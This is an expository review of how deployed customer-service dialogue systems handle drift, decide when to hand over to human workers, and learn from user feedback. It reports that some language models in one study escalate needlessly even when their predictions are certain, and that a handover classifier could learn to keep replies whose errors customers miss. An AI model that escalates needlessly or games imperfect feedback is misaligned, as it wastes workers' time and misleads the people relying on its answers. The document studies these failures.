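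The change may also be in the system rather than the customers. *AI Assurance* (2026) warns that providers update hosted language models without always announcing it. In its example, a travel assistant stops following an instruction to recommend non-stop flights first, and satisfaction falls for weeks before anyone finds the cause. The remedy is to run the same test conversations continuously. If the results change, the cause must be in the system or the test, because the customers' side of the conversations is fixed.

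A company can find out whether a change has caused more failures by having people check random samples of conversations from before and after it. With small samples, only large effects can be detected reliably. With 200 conversations from each period, a rise in failures from 10% to 18% gives a *z* of about 2.3, but a rise from 10% to 14% would usually go undetected.

### Drift in live assistants

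Operators have published little about how their users' behaviour changes. The most detailed figures come from Amazon and concern single spoken requests, such as playing a song, instead of long conversations. Do, Gaspers and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting temporal performance drop of deployed production spoken language understanding models*, followed a German commercial assistant through 52 three-week cycles. In each, they trained a model on the latest data and compared its error rate on current requests with its error rate on those from the next cycle. The error rate is the number of wrong intents and slots, divided by the number of slots plus one. The last column below follows from their published percentages:

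| Type of request | Largest fall in error (points) | Largest rise (points) | Cycles with a rise above 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2 of 52 |
| Smart home | 4.0 | 3.3 | 2 of 52 |
| Shopping | 6.1 | 4.1 | 10 of 52 |
| Video | 7.5 | 10.0 | 14 of 52 |

Performance can drop seriously within three weeks, but usually doesn't. Error fell in many cycles, so some of the variation is probably due to chance or a run of easier requests. The researchers attribute drift to new songs and films, changing habits and added functions. Much of it may therefore come from changes in what customers want, and the figures provide little information about changes in how they try to get it.

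Amazon also tried to detect these drops without labels, to avoid retraining models unnecessarily. Do, Gaspers and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Need-Based Spoken Language Understanding Model Updates*, built a detector from signals such as vocabulary, distance and confidence. The most consistently useful signal was the change in the model's average confidence about slot values. In one group of 100 past releases, only 45 models had avoided a rise in error. Of the models the detector judged safe to keep, 75.8% had avoided one. This is much better than choosing at random, but about a quarter of those judgements were still wrong.

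In a ten-day live trial, Amazon retrained only the half of its models that the detector selected. Errors didn't rise significantly compared with retraining all the models, and processor costs for training fell by 46.4%. Amazon didn't test a version without any retraining because of the risk to customers, so the trial can't show whether the detector chose the right half.

*Temporal Generalization for Spoken Language Understanding* (Gaspers, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reports both gradual and seasonal drift in 20 months of German and Portuguese requests, but omits the details as confidential. Its examples of seasonal requests include asking about snow and switching on Christmas lights. Comparing December with November could therefore flag a change that comparing it with the previous December would not.

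*Bootstrapping a User-Centered Task-Oriented Dialogue System* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the live users of TacoBot, a university team's Alexa assistant for cooking and home improvement. In about 10% of sampled conversations, users tried to chat with it, for instance about its favourite food. The welcome message had suggested about 44% of the tasks that users started, so changing the message could change the mix of requests even if the users stayed the same. The team reviewed conversations in near real time and noticed that TacoBot repeated its last reply whenever someone said "cancel". They added one of those conversations to their automated tests, which stopped the fault from returning.

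## When should the system hand over to a person, and can it learn from what the person does?

When a system might make a mistake, it can pass the reply to a human worker. This is worthwhile when the system's chance of being right falls below a threshold, which depends on how much harm a mistake would do compared with the value of the worker's time. In an experiment with the modified restaurant bookings, workers wrote about a third of the replies and the share of correct replies rose from 82% to 96%, partly because the system learned from the workers. Companies now use similar methods in live customer service, but handovers often go badly when the customer is already upset.

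### One reply at a time

Rajendran and colleagues combine three parts: the memory network that talks to customers, a human worker, and a classifier that chooses between them. The memory network condenses the conversation so far into a short list of numbers, called the state vector, and uses it to pick a reply. The classifier is a second, smaller network that reads the same vector. Each turn works like this:

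1. The memory network computes the state vector.
2. The classifier gives a probability to each option (network or worker) and draws one at random using those probabilities.
3. If it draws the network, the customer receives the network's reply and reports whether it was right. The classifier earns +2 for a correct reply and −4 for a wrong one.
4. If it draws the worker, the worker replies and the classifier earns +1. The conversation and the worker's reply join the training data.

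The classifier learns by a policy-gradient method, which makes a choice more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. The same updates also adjust the memory network, making the state vector more likely to include information about the network's confidence.

After each batch of test data, the memory network trains on the workers' new replies. It then trains on two batches drawn at random from the enlarged training set, so it doesn't forget older conversations. The worker takes over for only one reply, and the classifier chooses again on the next turn.

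### The threshold that the rewards imply

Let *p* be the chance that the network's reply is right. Using the network earns, on average,

$$2p-4(1-p)=6p-4,$$

while the worker always earns 1. The network is therefore the better choice when 6*p* − 4 > 1, or *p* > 5/6, about 83%. Rajendran and colleagues also tried rewards of +1, +3 and −3. The network then earns 6*p* − 3, and the threshold drops to 2/3.

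If the classifier uses the network with probability *q* in some situation, its expected reward is *q*(6*p* − 4) + (1 − *q*), which changes with *q* at a rate of 6*p* − 5. On average, training therefore makes the classifier more likely to choose the network when *p* is above 5/6 and less likely when *p* is below 5/6, even though the classifier never calculates *p*.

This is a version of an older idea, the reject option, which lets a classifier decline to answer. Chow's rule, from 1970, assumes a penalty of 1 for a mistake, *c* for declining and 0 for a correct answer. The classifier should answer only if its most likely answer has a probability above 1 − *c*. Compared with a correct reply from the network, a handover loses one point and a wrong reply loses six, so *c* is 1/6 and the threshold is 5/6. Under the second set of rewards, a handover loses two points and a wrong reply loses six,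 so *c* is 1/3 and the penalty for using the worker's time doubles relative to the penalty for a mistake.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that to apply Chow's rule, a system only has to know whether the probability is above or below the threshold. With *c* at 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. That helps explain how a classifier can learn from rewards alone. It is still difficult to tell which side a probability is on when it is close to the threshold, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

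*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule in which the cost of declining can also vary from case to case. For example, a company might set a higher cost for handovers when all its workers are busy.

### How much the classifier added

The results below are percentages, averaged over five random orders of the same 1,000 test conversations. The workers' replies count as correct.

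| Rewards (worker, right, wrong) | Does the network learn? | Replies by the network | Replies correct | Conversations entirely correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No handover | No | 100 | 81.7 | 3.7 |
| +1, +2, −4 | No | 52.0 | 92.9 | 33.5 |
| +1, +2, −4 | Yes | 64.1 | 96.3 | 54.5 |
| +1, +3, −3 | No | 58.8 | 91.3 | 26.5 |
| +1, +3, −3 | Yes | 70.3 | 94.7 | 43.5 |

Much of the improvement would have happened without a classifier, because the worker is always right. If the fixed network had written a random 52% of the replies, the share of correct ones would have been

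$$1-0.52\times(1-0.817)\approx 90.5\%.$$

The classifier that chose which replies to hand over reached 92.9%. Random handover would have gained nine points, and the classifier's choices added only about 2.4 more.

According to the published figures, the classifier handed 48% of the turns to the worker and so caught 61% of the fixed network's mistakes. The network was right on about 86% of the turns it kept. It would also have been right on about 77% of the turns handed to the worker, so roughly three handovers in four were needless.

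We can also score the fixed network by the rewards. With the first set of rewards, handing over every reply would earn 1.00 per turn, never handing over would earn 0.90, and the classifier earned 1.09. With the second set, never handing over would earn 1.90, more than the classifier's 1.66. This is partly because the classifier started untrained and its early guesses count towards the average. Rajendran and colleagues suggest training it before deployment.

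Learning from the worker improved the results much more. The network answered 64% of the turns itself, about 94% of them correctly, and the average reward rose to 1.42. Overall, 96.3% of replies were correct. Random handover at the same rate would have given 88.3% with the original network and 94.1% with the final one, so the classifier's choices probably still helped. A variant that adjusted the amount of old training data according to how much the network seemed to have forgotten did about as well.

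The results depended heavily on the order of the conversations. Across the five orders, the share of entirely correct conversations ranged from 38.3% to 65.2%.

After the test, the network alone got 90.8% of replies and 14.8% of conversations right, up from 81.7% and 3.7%. But Rajendran and colleagues measured this on the same 1,000 conversations in which it had just learned from the worker. Its accuracy with new customers could be lower, although the bookings are so repetitive that the difference may be small. Testing the network on conversations kept out of the online training would have shown how large the difference was.

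The percentages might also understate how hard the worker's job is. A booking takes about 18 replies, and the worker writes six or seven of them, scattered through the conversation, and has to catch up on what was said each time. The rewards apply the same penalty to each of these replies, so they don't encourage the classifier to group them together.

### A perfect worker and a truthful customer

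The test uses the recorded reply as the worker's answer and as the standard for judging the network's answer. This assumes that workers never make mistakes and that customers always notice when an answer is wrong. Rajendran and colleagues think the first assumption might hold in real deployments but have doubts about the second.

Suppose customers accept a share *f* of the wrong replies as correct. The classifier then earns +2 for those replies, and the threshold it learns falls from 5/6 to

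$$\frac{5/6-f}{1-f}.$$

If customers miss half of the mistakes, the threshold is 67% instead of 83%. This could easily happen, since a diner can't tell that a phone number is wrong before calling it. The classifier would learn to keep the replies whose mistakes are hardest to notice.

A worker who sometimes makes mistakes also lowers the threshold, but this time the change is justified. If the worker is right with probability *h*, and a mistake costs six points whoever makes it, the network should reply when *p* > *h* − 1/6. With a worker who is right 95% of the time, the threshold is about 78%. The worker's mistakes also enter the training data, which is a bigger problem.

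### The Incremental Dialogue System

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Incremental Learning from Scratch for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, built a system that decides when to hand over to a person by measuring its own uncertainty. They also built a new dataset for it, because they were wary of deleting user behaviour from restaurant-booking dialogues. For instance, deleting the turns where a customer changes the request can change which restaurant the system should recommend later.

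Their dataset contains scripted customer-service conversations in Chinese, divided into five stages. The first covers product information, payment and delivery. The second adds questions about whether a product meets some condition, and the third adds comparisons of two products. The fourth adds after-sales requests, such as returns and network faults. In the fifth, customers also express emotions, and the system should respond to both the emotion and the request. Each stage has 20,000 training conversations and 5,000 test conversations. The researchers train a system on an early stage and test it on the fifth.

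Many of these new needs are new tasks. A system trained on the first stage has never handled a return, so a request for one is closer to an out-of-scope request than to unseen behaviour. Training on the fourth stage comes closest to testing unseen behaviour, because the only addition is that customers say how they feel.

To measure its uncertainty, the system summarises the conversation and uses the summary to define a bell-shaped distribution over a hidden variable. It draws 50 values from this distribution, and each value gives a set of probabilities for the possible replies. In a familiar conversation, the 50 sets should be similar. The system hands over to a person if the sets' average divergence from their mean is above 0.3.

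That check fails early in training, because the 50 draws agree even though the system has not yet learned which reply is right. Each draw gives every reply nearly the same probability. The system therefore also hands over to a person if the most likely reply has an average probability below 0.3.

The worker then either picks one of the system's top suggestions or writes a new reply, which joins the list of possible replies. The system trains on each of the worker's replies once. The table shows results on the fifth stage, in percent. The memory network answers everything, and the accuracy of the Incremental Dialogue System (IDS) covers only the replies it kept:

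| Training stage | Memory network: correct | Fixed IDS: correct | Fixed IDS: handed over | Learning IDS: correct | Learning IDS: handed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50.5 | 78.6 | 42.0 | 98.1 | 79.4 |
| Second | 50.4 | 77.3 | 35.5 | 96.7 | 79.0 |
| Third | 64.0 | 83.2 | 30.4 | 99.0 | 66.6 |
| Fourth | 77.4 | 92.7 | 32.0 | 99.7 | 62.8 |

The learning version is nearly always right, but it hands over most of its replies, about twice as many as the fixed version. In the restaurant experiment, by contrast, learning reduced the share of replies that came from the worker. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suspect that the system forgets old skills as it learns new ones and has to hand those over again. They left out the step of mixing in old conversations, mainly to save computation.

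In other runs, the system started with no training at all. On the fifth stage, it handed over 61.6% of the replies during the 20,000 training conversations. In the test, with learning switched off, it handed over 24.1% and got 99.9% of the rest right. On the simplest stage, it handed over only 0.3% in the test. All kinds of request appeared together from the start in these runs, so the system could keep training on each of them. A company whose customers develop new needs later would not have that advantage.

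### Comparing the two designs

The restaurant classifier learns from what happens after the network replies, so it can learn to identify situations where the network is often wrong despite being confident. IDS receives no feedback on the replies it keeps. If it is confident in a wrong reply about returns, it never hands the question to a person and so doesn't learn the correct reply. However, it doesn't depend on customers to recognise mistakes.

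A company can also set the restaurant classifier's threshold by deciding how much a mistake and a handover cost. The two thresholds in IDS don't correspond to costs in this way. The researchers set both to 0.3 after preliminary experiments, as a compromise between accuracy and the worker's load, so a company with different costs would have to search for its own values.

The published scores can't show which design is better at choosing when to hand over, because the two were tested on different datasets. If the worker is always right, the fixed IDS trained on the fourth stage gives customers about 95% correct replies while handing over 32%, and the fixed restaurant system gives 93% while handing over 48%. But an emotional remark contains new words, so it should be easier to recognise as unfamiliar than a second refusal phrased exactly like the first. Testing both methods on both datasets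 would make the comparison fair.

### When language models choose to ask

A language model can decide for itself whether to act or ask a person, but its threshold may be far from the one the company wants. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested eight models on single decisions, such as whether a hotel guest will cancel or a lender will approve a loan. Each model made a prediction, then chose between acting on it and escalating to a person. The prompt included a statistic showing how accurate such predictions usually are. With $c_\ell$ as the cost of the person's time and $c_w$ as the cost of a mistake, the best threshold is

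$$\tau^*=1-\frac{c_\ell}{c_w},$$

which is Chow's rule again.

The researchers estimated each model's actual threshold as the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. These ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to more than 100% for two models, so those two would escalate more often than not even if their predictions were certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. GPT-5-nano's was 91%, although it is closely related to GPT-5-mini.

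Telling the model the penalties for mistakes and for escalating helped most when it could also reason before answering. When the penalty for a mistake was four times the penalty for escalating, Qwen3.5-9B made the better choice 62.0% of the time. Stating the penalties raised this to 63.9%, reasoning alone left it at 61.9%, and the two together raised it to 78.8%. For GPT-5-mini, the same combination raised it from 64.7% to 87.1%.

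After training on worked examples of the calculation, Qwen3.5-9B made almost perfect choices, including on a type of decision left out of the training. Without the accuracy statistic, the model invented one, usually too high, and made the right choice only about 84% of the time. A customer-service agent has no such statistic, so it has to estimate its own chance of being right, which is harder than the calculation.

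A model's confidence may be accurate on average but unreliable in particular situations. GPT-5-mini's estimates of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to the true 78%, but were as much as 38 points too low in some situations and 27 points too high in others. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a mathematical analysis of agents that can escalate partway through a task, concludes that improving confidence estimates helps more than improving the decision rule.

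### A worker who arrives late

Real workers also have to deal with whatever the system has already done in the conversation. The best evidence on this comes from a field experiment at Alibaba's shopping site Taobao in August 2024. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 680,676 chats by 647 workers. Alibaba randomly gave some workers an AI agent, which handled standard requests under their supervision while they dealt with the other chats.

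The supervising worker could take over at any time. Two algorithms could also force a handover. One detected requests that had moved beyond what the agent could do, and the other detected frustration or doubt in the customer's messages. Only 35% of the agent's chats finished without a handover.

Chats that the agent could handle became about 15% shorter on average, but their ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Repeat contact within seven days did not change significantly in the main analysis, but it rose by 2.5 points in a version that used hourly data. The workers' other chats received slightly better ratings, possibly because the agent had freed some of their attention.

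The researchers then paired each of the agent's chats with a similar one that a worker had handled alone. The table gives the differences. (They estimated duration on a logarithmic scale, and the table converts their figures to ordinary percentages.)

| Handover | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Repeat contact (points) | Rating (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request beyond the agent | 44.1% | +21% | +0.4 | −0.01 |
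| Frustrated or doubtful customer | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 | −0.93 |
| Worker's own decision | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 | −0.52 |
| None | 35.0% | −48% | −0.6 | −0.86 |

Human workers seem to recover well when they take over a request that is too difficult for the agent. The chats take longer, but customers are about as satisfied as if a person had helped them from the start. But when a handover follows signs of frustration, which tends to happen late in the chat, customers give much lower ratings and come back more often.

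However, the table probably exaggerates the harm from late handovers. The paired chats match in features such as the type of problem and the tone of the customer's first message, but the frustrated group contains only chats that later went wrong, while the comparison group includes many that went smoothly. Some of the frustrated customers would have become upset with a human agent too. To measure the effect of timing, Alibaba could randomly vary the frustration detector's sensitivity.

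Wang, Zhu and colleagues also found that workers put less effort into these chats. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after a technical handover, and were less likely to take the initiative. The researchers suggest that workers see an angry customer as a lost cause. The difference in message count is fairly small, though, and a worker who joins late may have less left to ask.

The low ratings for chats without a handover are harder to explain. Customers rated the agent far lower than a person, but they contacted the company again about as often as usual, so it seems to have solved their problems. Wang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the low ratings to the agent's style of communication. Some of these customers may also have wanted a person and never got one, and the detectors and the repeat-contact rate might not show this.

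### Needless and missed transfers

A needless transfer wastes a worker's time, and a missed one leaves the customer with a system that can't help. Most tests of language-model agents don't count these two errors separately. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026), for example, counts an appropriate transfer as a success in its benchmark of 500 scenarios based on real support calls. A rule-based program can check whether the agent used the required tools but not whether a transfer was justified, so five language models judged each conversation.

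The judges often disagreed. The best agent, GPT-5.4, passed 33.8% of the scenarios according to the strictest judge and 58.6% according to the most lenient. On average, two judges gave the same verdict 84.2% of the time, but most agents failed most scenarios, so the judges would often have agreed by chance. Their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Laskar and colleagues did not compare the verdicts with human ones, so it is unclear which judge is most accurate.

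Needless transfers seem to cause only a small share of failures in the studies that count them. *τ-Emotion-Bench* includes them in a group of policy and interaction faults that makes up 4% to 10% of the faults in each domain. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) analyses failures on τ²-Bench and lists one agent that transferred the customer when it should have kept troubleshooting, and four that never tried the right fix. Those four might count as missed transfers if a person could have solved the problem, but the benchmark has no person to take over.

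*Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the handovers by a bank's fraud agent were appropriate, and that the agent made more than 90% of the necessary ones. The share of appropriate handovers would be lower if fewer customers needed a person, as with the detectors of unfamiliar messages.

Some designers prefer to have fixed rules, rather than the language model, decide when to hand over. The system in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) counts how often the agent has asked for clarification and how often the customer has asked for a person. The agent can propose a handover, but rules based on these counts decide whether it happens. This makes the decision easier to check and prevents a single keyword from triggering it, but a customer who asks plainly for a person might have to ask more than once.

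A company can measure both missed and needless transfers in its own conversations. To find missed transfers, workers can review a random sample of the chats that the system didn't transfer. To find needless ones, the system can draft a hidden reply whenever a worker takes over, and someone who doesn't know who wrote the draft can judge it.

### Learning from workers in live systems

The nearest current equivalent of the restaurant experiment runs at T-Tech. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses the same support software as the staff. It first learns to imitate their recorded actions. It then suggests actions, and a worker accepts or corrects each one that could affect the customer. A second model, the critic, learns from these verdicts to estimate whether a suggestion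 is right. Finally, the agent acts alone when the critic's score is high enough and otherwise hands control to a worker, who can hand it back afterwards.

The critic serves the same purpose as the restaurant classifier, but it learns from staff instead of customers, and does so before the agent acts alone. The company also sets the threshold differently, so that workers would accept, say, 90% of the approved actions. This target is an average, so some approved actions can be much less certain than 90%. A threshold based on costs would stop each action that was too risky.

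The system completed 45% of sessions without a worker. It cut workers' active time per customer by 39% compared with staff working alone, from 227 to 139 seconds, with no significant change in the quality of the outcome. It cut that time by 16% compared with an existing chatbot with scripted steps. Workers accepted 87% of the clicks it suggested but only 51% of the messages it suggested sending to customers.

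The agent also learned from corrections. Trained on 170,000 recorded actions, it chose the right action in 71.3% of ordinary cases and 14.9% of cases where workers had rejected an earlier suggestion. Adding 40,000 corrections raised accuracy after a rejection to 25.7% and left accuracy in ordinary cases almost unchanged at 71.1%. With the same corrections but only 40,000 recorded actions, accuracy was 59.1% in ordinary cases and 20.0% after a rejection, so the old data was worth keeping.

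But the feedback is noisy. In a sample of rejected suggestions, Borovkov and colleagues found that 37.2% were rejected because of a worker's preference or an optional step. Learning from these as mistakes could make the critic too cautious. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) collects more detailed feedback. Staff choose between two suggested replies, say whether they would use one, judge whether the system found relevant information, and add anything missing. A second reviewer and a language model then check these answers for conflicts.

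Even a staff member's correct reply may be a bad example for the agent to imitate. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,760 staff replies about T-Tech's referral programme. Only 74.8% of the 8,680 factual claims in them could be fully confirmed from the documents and customer records available to the agent. Many of the others may have been true, because staff can see records that the agent can't. But an agent that copies such replies learns to make claims that its available information doesn't support.

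The researchers used the unconfirmed claims to find gaps in the agent's documents and tools, and the confirmed ones to train it. The main part of the reward is

$$p\,(0.3+0.7c),$$

where *p* now measures how well the agent's claims are supported by what it looked up, and *c* measures how many of the worker's confirmed claims it covers. A fully supported answer that covers none of them earns 0.3. An answer that covers them all but has support for only half of its own claims earns 0.5. The agent can therefore learn from the worker without having to repeat everything the worker said.

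In an eight-day randomised trial, the share of conversations that closed without a worker rose from 63.3% with the old scripted bot to 80.8% with the new agent. Repeat contact within 48 hours also fell, from 34.1% to 28.9%, which matters because a conversation can close without the problem being solved. The number of handovers is a poor measure on its own. In an earlier trial, an agent trained to imitate a stronger model closed 82.2% of customers' requests without a worker, nearly as many as the final agent's 84.4%, but reviewers found critical errors in 3.1% of its conversations, compared with 0.9% of the final agent's.

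## Can the system learn from its users after deployment without new damage?

Customers also give feedback when they correct the system, rephrase a request or leave, and the system can learn a lot from it. When Amazon rewrote Alexa requests using other customers' rephrasings, failures on those requests fell by more than 30%. But an update can erase old skills, teach the system the wrong lesson from ambiguous feedback, or help most customers while harming a few. Companies can limit the damage by restricting how much each update changes and testing it on a small share of customers first.

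### Corrections before rewards

In their 2018 study of learning from corrections, Liu and colleagues trained a cinema-ticket system in three stages:

1. The system learned to imitate 100,000 generated conversations.
2. It talked to users with its own policy. After each turn, the user corrected any mistakes in its record of what they wanted, such as the film or the date. The corrected conversations joined the training data, and the system trained again on all of it.
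3. It practised with reinforcement learning. The user reported only whether the booking had succeeded, which earned 15 points, and each turn cost one point.

A simulated user played the customer in the live conversations of the second and third stages, so the corrections were presumably perfect. The simulated user also used phrasings that were not in the training data. The system's record of the customer's wishes was entirely right 84.6% of the time in recorded conversations but only 50.5% in live ones. After 500 corrected conversations, the live figure rose to 67.5%.

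A system that learned from rewards alone still almost always failed its task after 10,000 conversations. When the system had first learned by imitation, rewards improved it steadily. Adding 500 or 1,000 corrected conversations between imitation and rewards improved it quickly and led to a higher success rate.

Corrections help because they give the right answer at the turn where the system went wrong. A reward is a single number for a whole conversation, and conversations in this dataset averaged 8.4 turns, so the system must learn by trial and error which turn mattered. If it keeps getting the film wrong, nearly every conversation fails and there are few successes to reinforce. Corrections also cover situations that the system's own mistakes create.

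The system that went straight from imitation to learning from rewards had the shortest successful conversations, but only because it failed the harder tasks, which take longer.

Crowd workers rated each system turn from 1 to 5 in 100 conversations per version. The average rating rose from 3.99 after imitation to 4.38 after corrections and 4.60 after rewards. However, the conversations were with a simulated user, and real customers are unlikely to check the system's notes after every turn.

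### When a customer tries again

Customers often repeat a failed request in different words. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019) used these rephrasings as free labels for Alexa. If one customer says "play maj and dragons", fails, and then succeeds with "play imagine dragons", Alexa can substitute the second request when the next customer says the first.

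The method groups a customer's requests into a session if they are no more than 45 seconds apart. It then combines three months of sessions from millions of customers into a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next step depends only on the current one. Each session ends in success or failure. The system replaces request *s* with request *t* if

$$P(\text{success}\mid t)\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}P_n(t\mid s)>P(\text{success}\mid s).$$

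Here $P_n(t\mid s)$ is the probability that a customer who starts with *s* is making request *t* after *n* further attempts, and *P*(success | *t*) is the probability that the session then ends successfully. The left side is therefore the share of sessions starting with *s* that end in success at *t*. In the paper's example, one request never succeeds directly, but two thirds of the sessions that start with it should end successfully at "play despicable me", so Alexa replaces the original request with that one.

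In a live trial lasting over two weeks, these rewrites reduced failures by more than 30%. Three months after release, 11.8 rewrites had significantly improved customers' results for every one that had made them worse, so about 8% of the rewrites with a significant effect were harmful. One bad rewrite changed a request for Lil Wayne's album "Carter Five" to "Carter Four". Ponnusamy and colleagues suggest that such errors can occur when the original request fails for a period and customers settle for something similar. Amazon blocks any rewrite that fails significantly more often than the original request.

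The method would need changes for bookings. A customer who asks for Indian food and then French food may have changed their mind, and a system that treated the second request as a correction of the first would learn to book the wrong restaurant.

### Keeping an update close to the current system

Amazon also used customer feedback to improve how Alexa chooses a skill, the program that handles a request. A new policy learns from logs of the current policy's choices and an estimate of how satisfied each customer was. If it simply maximises estimated satisfaction, errors in the estimates can cause large, sudden changes in its choices.

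In *Scalable and Robust Self-Learning for Skill Routing in Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems*, Kachuee, Nam and colleagues (2022) limited these changes by mixing two models, one that copies the current policy and one trained to increase user satisfaction. Suppose the second model matches the current policy 80% of the time for some type of request, and the company requires 90%. Sending half of these requests to the copying model raises the overall match to 90%.

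Kachuee and Lee (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization for Controlled Self-Learning in Conversational AI Systems*, instead built the limit into training. With $\pi_0$ as the current policy and $\pi_\theta$ as the new one, they define the replication rate for a request *x* as

$$R_\theta(x)=1-\tfrac12\sum_a\left|\pi_\theta(a\mid x)-\pi_0(a\mid x)\right|,$$

and require

$$c_k^{\min}\le R_\theta(x)\le c_k^{\max}$$

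for each domain *k*. If the current policy chooses between two skills with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the new one with 70% and 30%, the replication rate is 80%. In one configuration, shopping had to stay between 99% and 100%, while general knowledge could range from 80% to 95%. The upper limit forces the policy to try some alternatives. Training adds a penalty whenever a rate falls outside its range, and adjusts the size of the penalty as it goes, so an update can still break the limits occasionally.

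Amazon tested each method live for a week with about six million customers, aiming for 99% replication. The mixing method achieved 98.13% and had no significant effect on satisfaction. The newer method achieved 99.11%, raised satisfaction by 0.19%, and broke the limits 38% less often. The two tests ran in separate phases, each with its own control group, so timing could explain some of the difference.

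A high replication rate does not guarantee safety. The limits apply to domains, not groups of customers, so the 1% of choices that change could all affect the same people. Small changes can also accumulate. After fifty updates that each replicate 99% of the previous policy's choices, the final policy is only guaranteed to match the original half the time. A policy that stays close to the current one also keeps most of the current policy's mistakes.

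### Updating language-model agents from their logs

An agent built on a language model can learn from its logs either by storing lessons in an external memory, as the fixed models in *Learning on the Job* (2026) do, or by having a developer change the model itself. *Sleep-Time Training* (2026) changes the model while the user is away. According to the paper, logged sessions can't be used for training as they are, so its method repairs faulty steps first.

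A customer's reply can contain several lessons that apply to different situations. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to split each reply into parts and sort them into three types. A fix is something every valid answer needed, such as a corrected fact. A preference is something only some valid answers would include, such as an analogy about kitchens. The rest, such as an unrelated request for a poem, teaches nothing about the original task.

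Feedback that fixes a mistake changes the model's default behaviour. When feedback expresses a preference, a separate component learns when that preference applies and suggests a revision only then. In customer service, "that's the wrong date" should change the default, but "keep it short, I'm driving" shouldn't make the agent curt with everyone. To protect existing behaviour, the training for fixes also penalises the model for moving away from what it would have said without the feedback.

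A dialogue system can improve measurably after a small number of conversations. *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025) describes a restaurant system that gained about five points on a combined measure of dialogue quality after learning from 20 conversations with recruited users. No one labelled the conversations; a learned reward model judged the replies. However, 20 conversations can't cover many kinds of customer, so the result is little evidence of who might be worse off.

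### Skills that an update erases

Training on new conversations changes the same numbers in a network that store its older skills. Geishauser, van Niekerk and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Dialogue Policy for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, measured the resulting loss by teaching policies about five domains, such as trains and hotels, one after another. If $m_{i,k}$ is the success rate in domain *i* after training stage *k*, the forgetting caused by the time stage *j* ends is

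$$F_{i,j}=\max_{k<j}m_{i,k}-m_{i,j}.$$

To limit forgetting, all the policies also trained on up to 5,000 stored conversations, with a penalty for departing from earlier choices. This was not enough for two standard designs, which still lost between 14 and 20 percentage points on average. A new design lost only one to three. It described every slot and action in words, interpreted these descriptions with a language model that stayed fixed during training, and used a separate mechanism to decide whether to stay on the user's current topic.

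People rated 77% of their conversations with the new design as successful, compared with 45% for one of the standard designs and 81% for a reference system with a separately trained policy for each domain. However, the experiment tested how policies learn new tasks, so it doesn't show how much a system forgets when customers pursue the same task in a new way.

Some forgetting is harmless, and Geishauser (2024) argued in the talk *Dense Rewards and Continual Reinforcement Learning for Task-oriented Dialogue Policies* that a system shouldn't lose marks for forgetting a task it will never see again. Geishauser's test environment instead mixes old and new domains, changes what users ask for every 1,000 conversations, and includes several types of user. Success fell whenever a new domain appeared, then recovered as the system learned. The related article, *Learning with an Open Horizon in Ever-Changing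 Dialogue Circumstances* (2024), reports better results when training takes account of rewards in future conversations as well as the current one. However, it is difficult for a company to know which tasks won't return. For example, a model retrained on summer logs may need to handle Christmas requests again in December.

### Feedback that misleads

When customers give up, they often leave the system nothing to learn from. If 70 of 100 customers with the same problem give up and 30 rephrase, the system learns only what the 30 wanted. Those who persist may also know the system better or care more about the task. Kachuee and colleagues give this as a reason not to rely on rephrasings alone, and instead use estimated satisfaction for all requests, but the system then also learns any errors in those estimates.

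The 2019 Alexa system can count silence as approval, because it treats a session as a success unless there is a sign of failure. It records a failure if Alexa can't find a song and the customer leaves, but apparently records a success if Alexa plays the wrong song and the customer walks out of the room.

The system's own corrections can also distort the feedback it learns from. Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI*, give the example of "play theme", which Alexa learns to replace with "play team by lorde". Customers are then satisfied, so "play theme" appears in the logs as a successful request. If the next update ignores the replacement, it treats the request as one that works unaided and removes the replacement. The failures return, the system relearns the replacement, and the cycle repeats.

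Treating every replacement as if the customer had said it causes the opposite error. If Alexa wrongly changes "play la da dee" to "play lady", the failure counts against the original request, which would have worked. The 2022 system therefore compares how well each request does with and without the replacement, and weights the replacement accordingly. In about six weeks of live tests, it reduced failures by 23% to 31% across six languages compared with the older method. In a separate test with repeated retraining, the older method got worse while the new one improved.

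The new method has weaknesses too. Rare requests provide too little evidence, so the most common customers largely determine what the system learns. If a popular replacement suddenly stops working, it may take about as many failures to outweigh its past successes. Ponnusamy and colleagues rely on other safeguards that update more often, and suggest giving recent feedback more weight.

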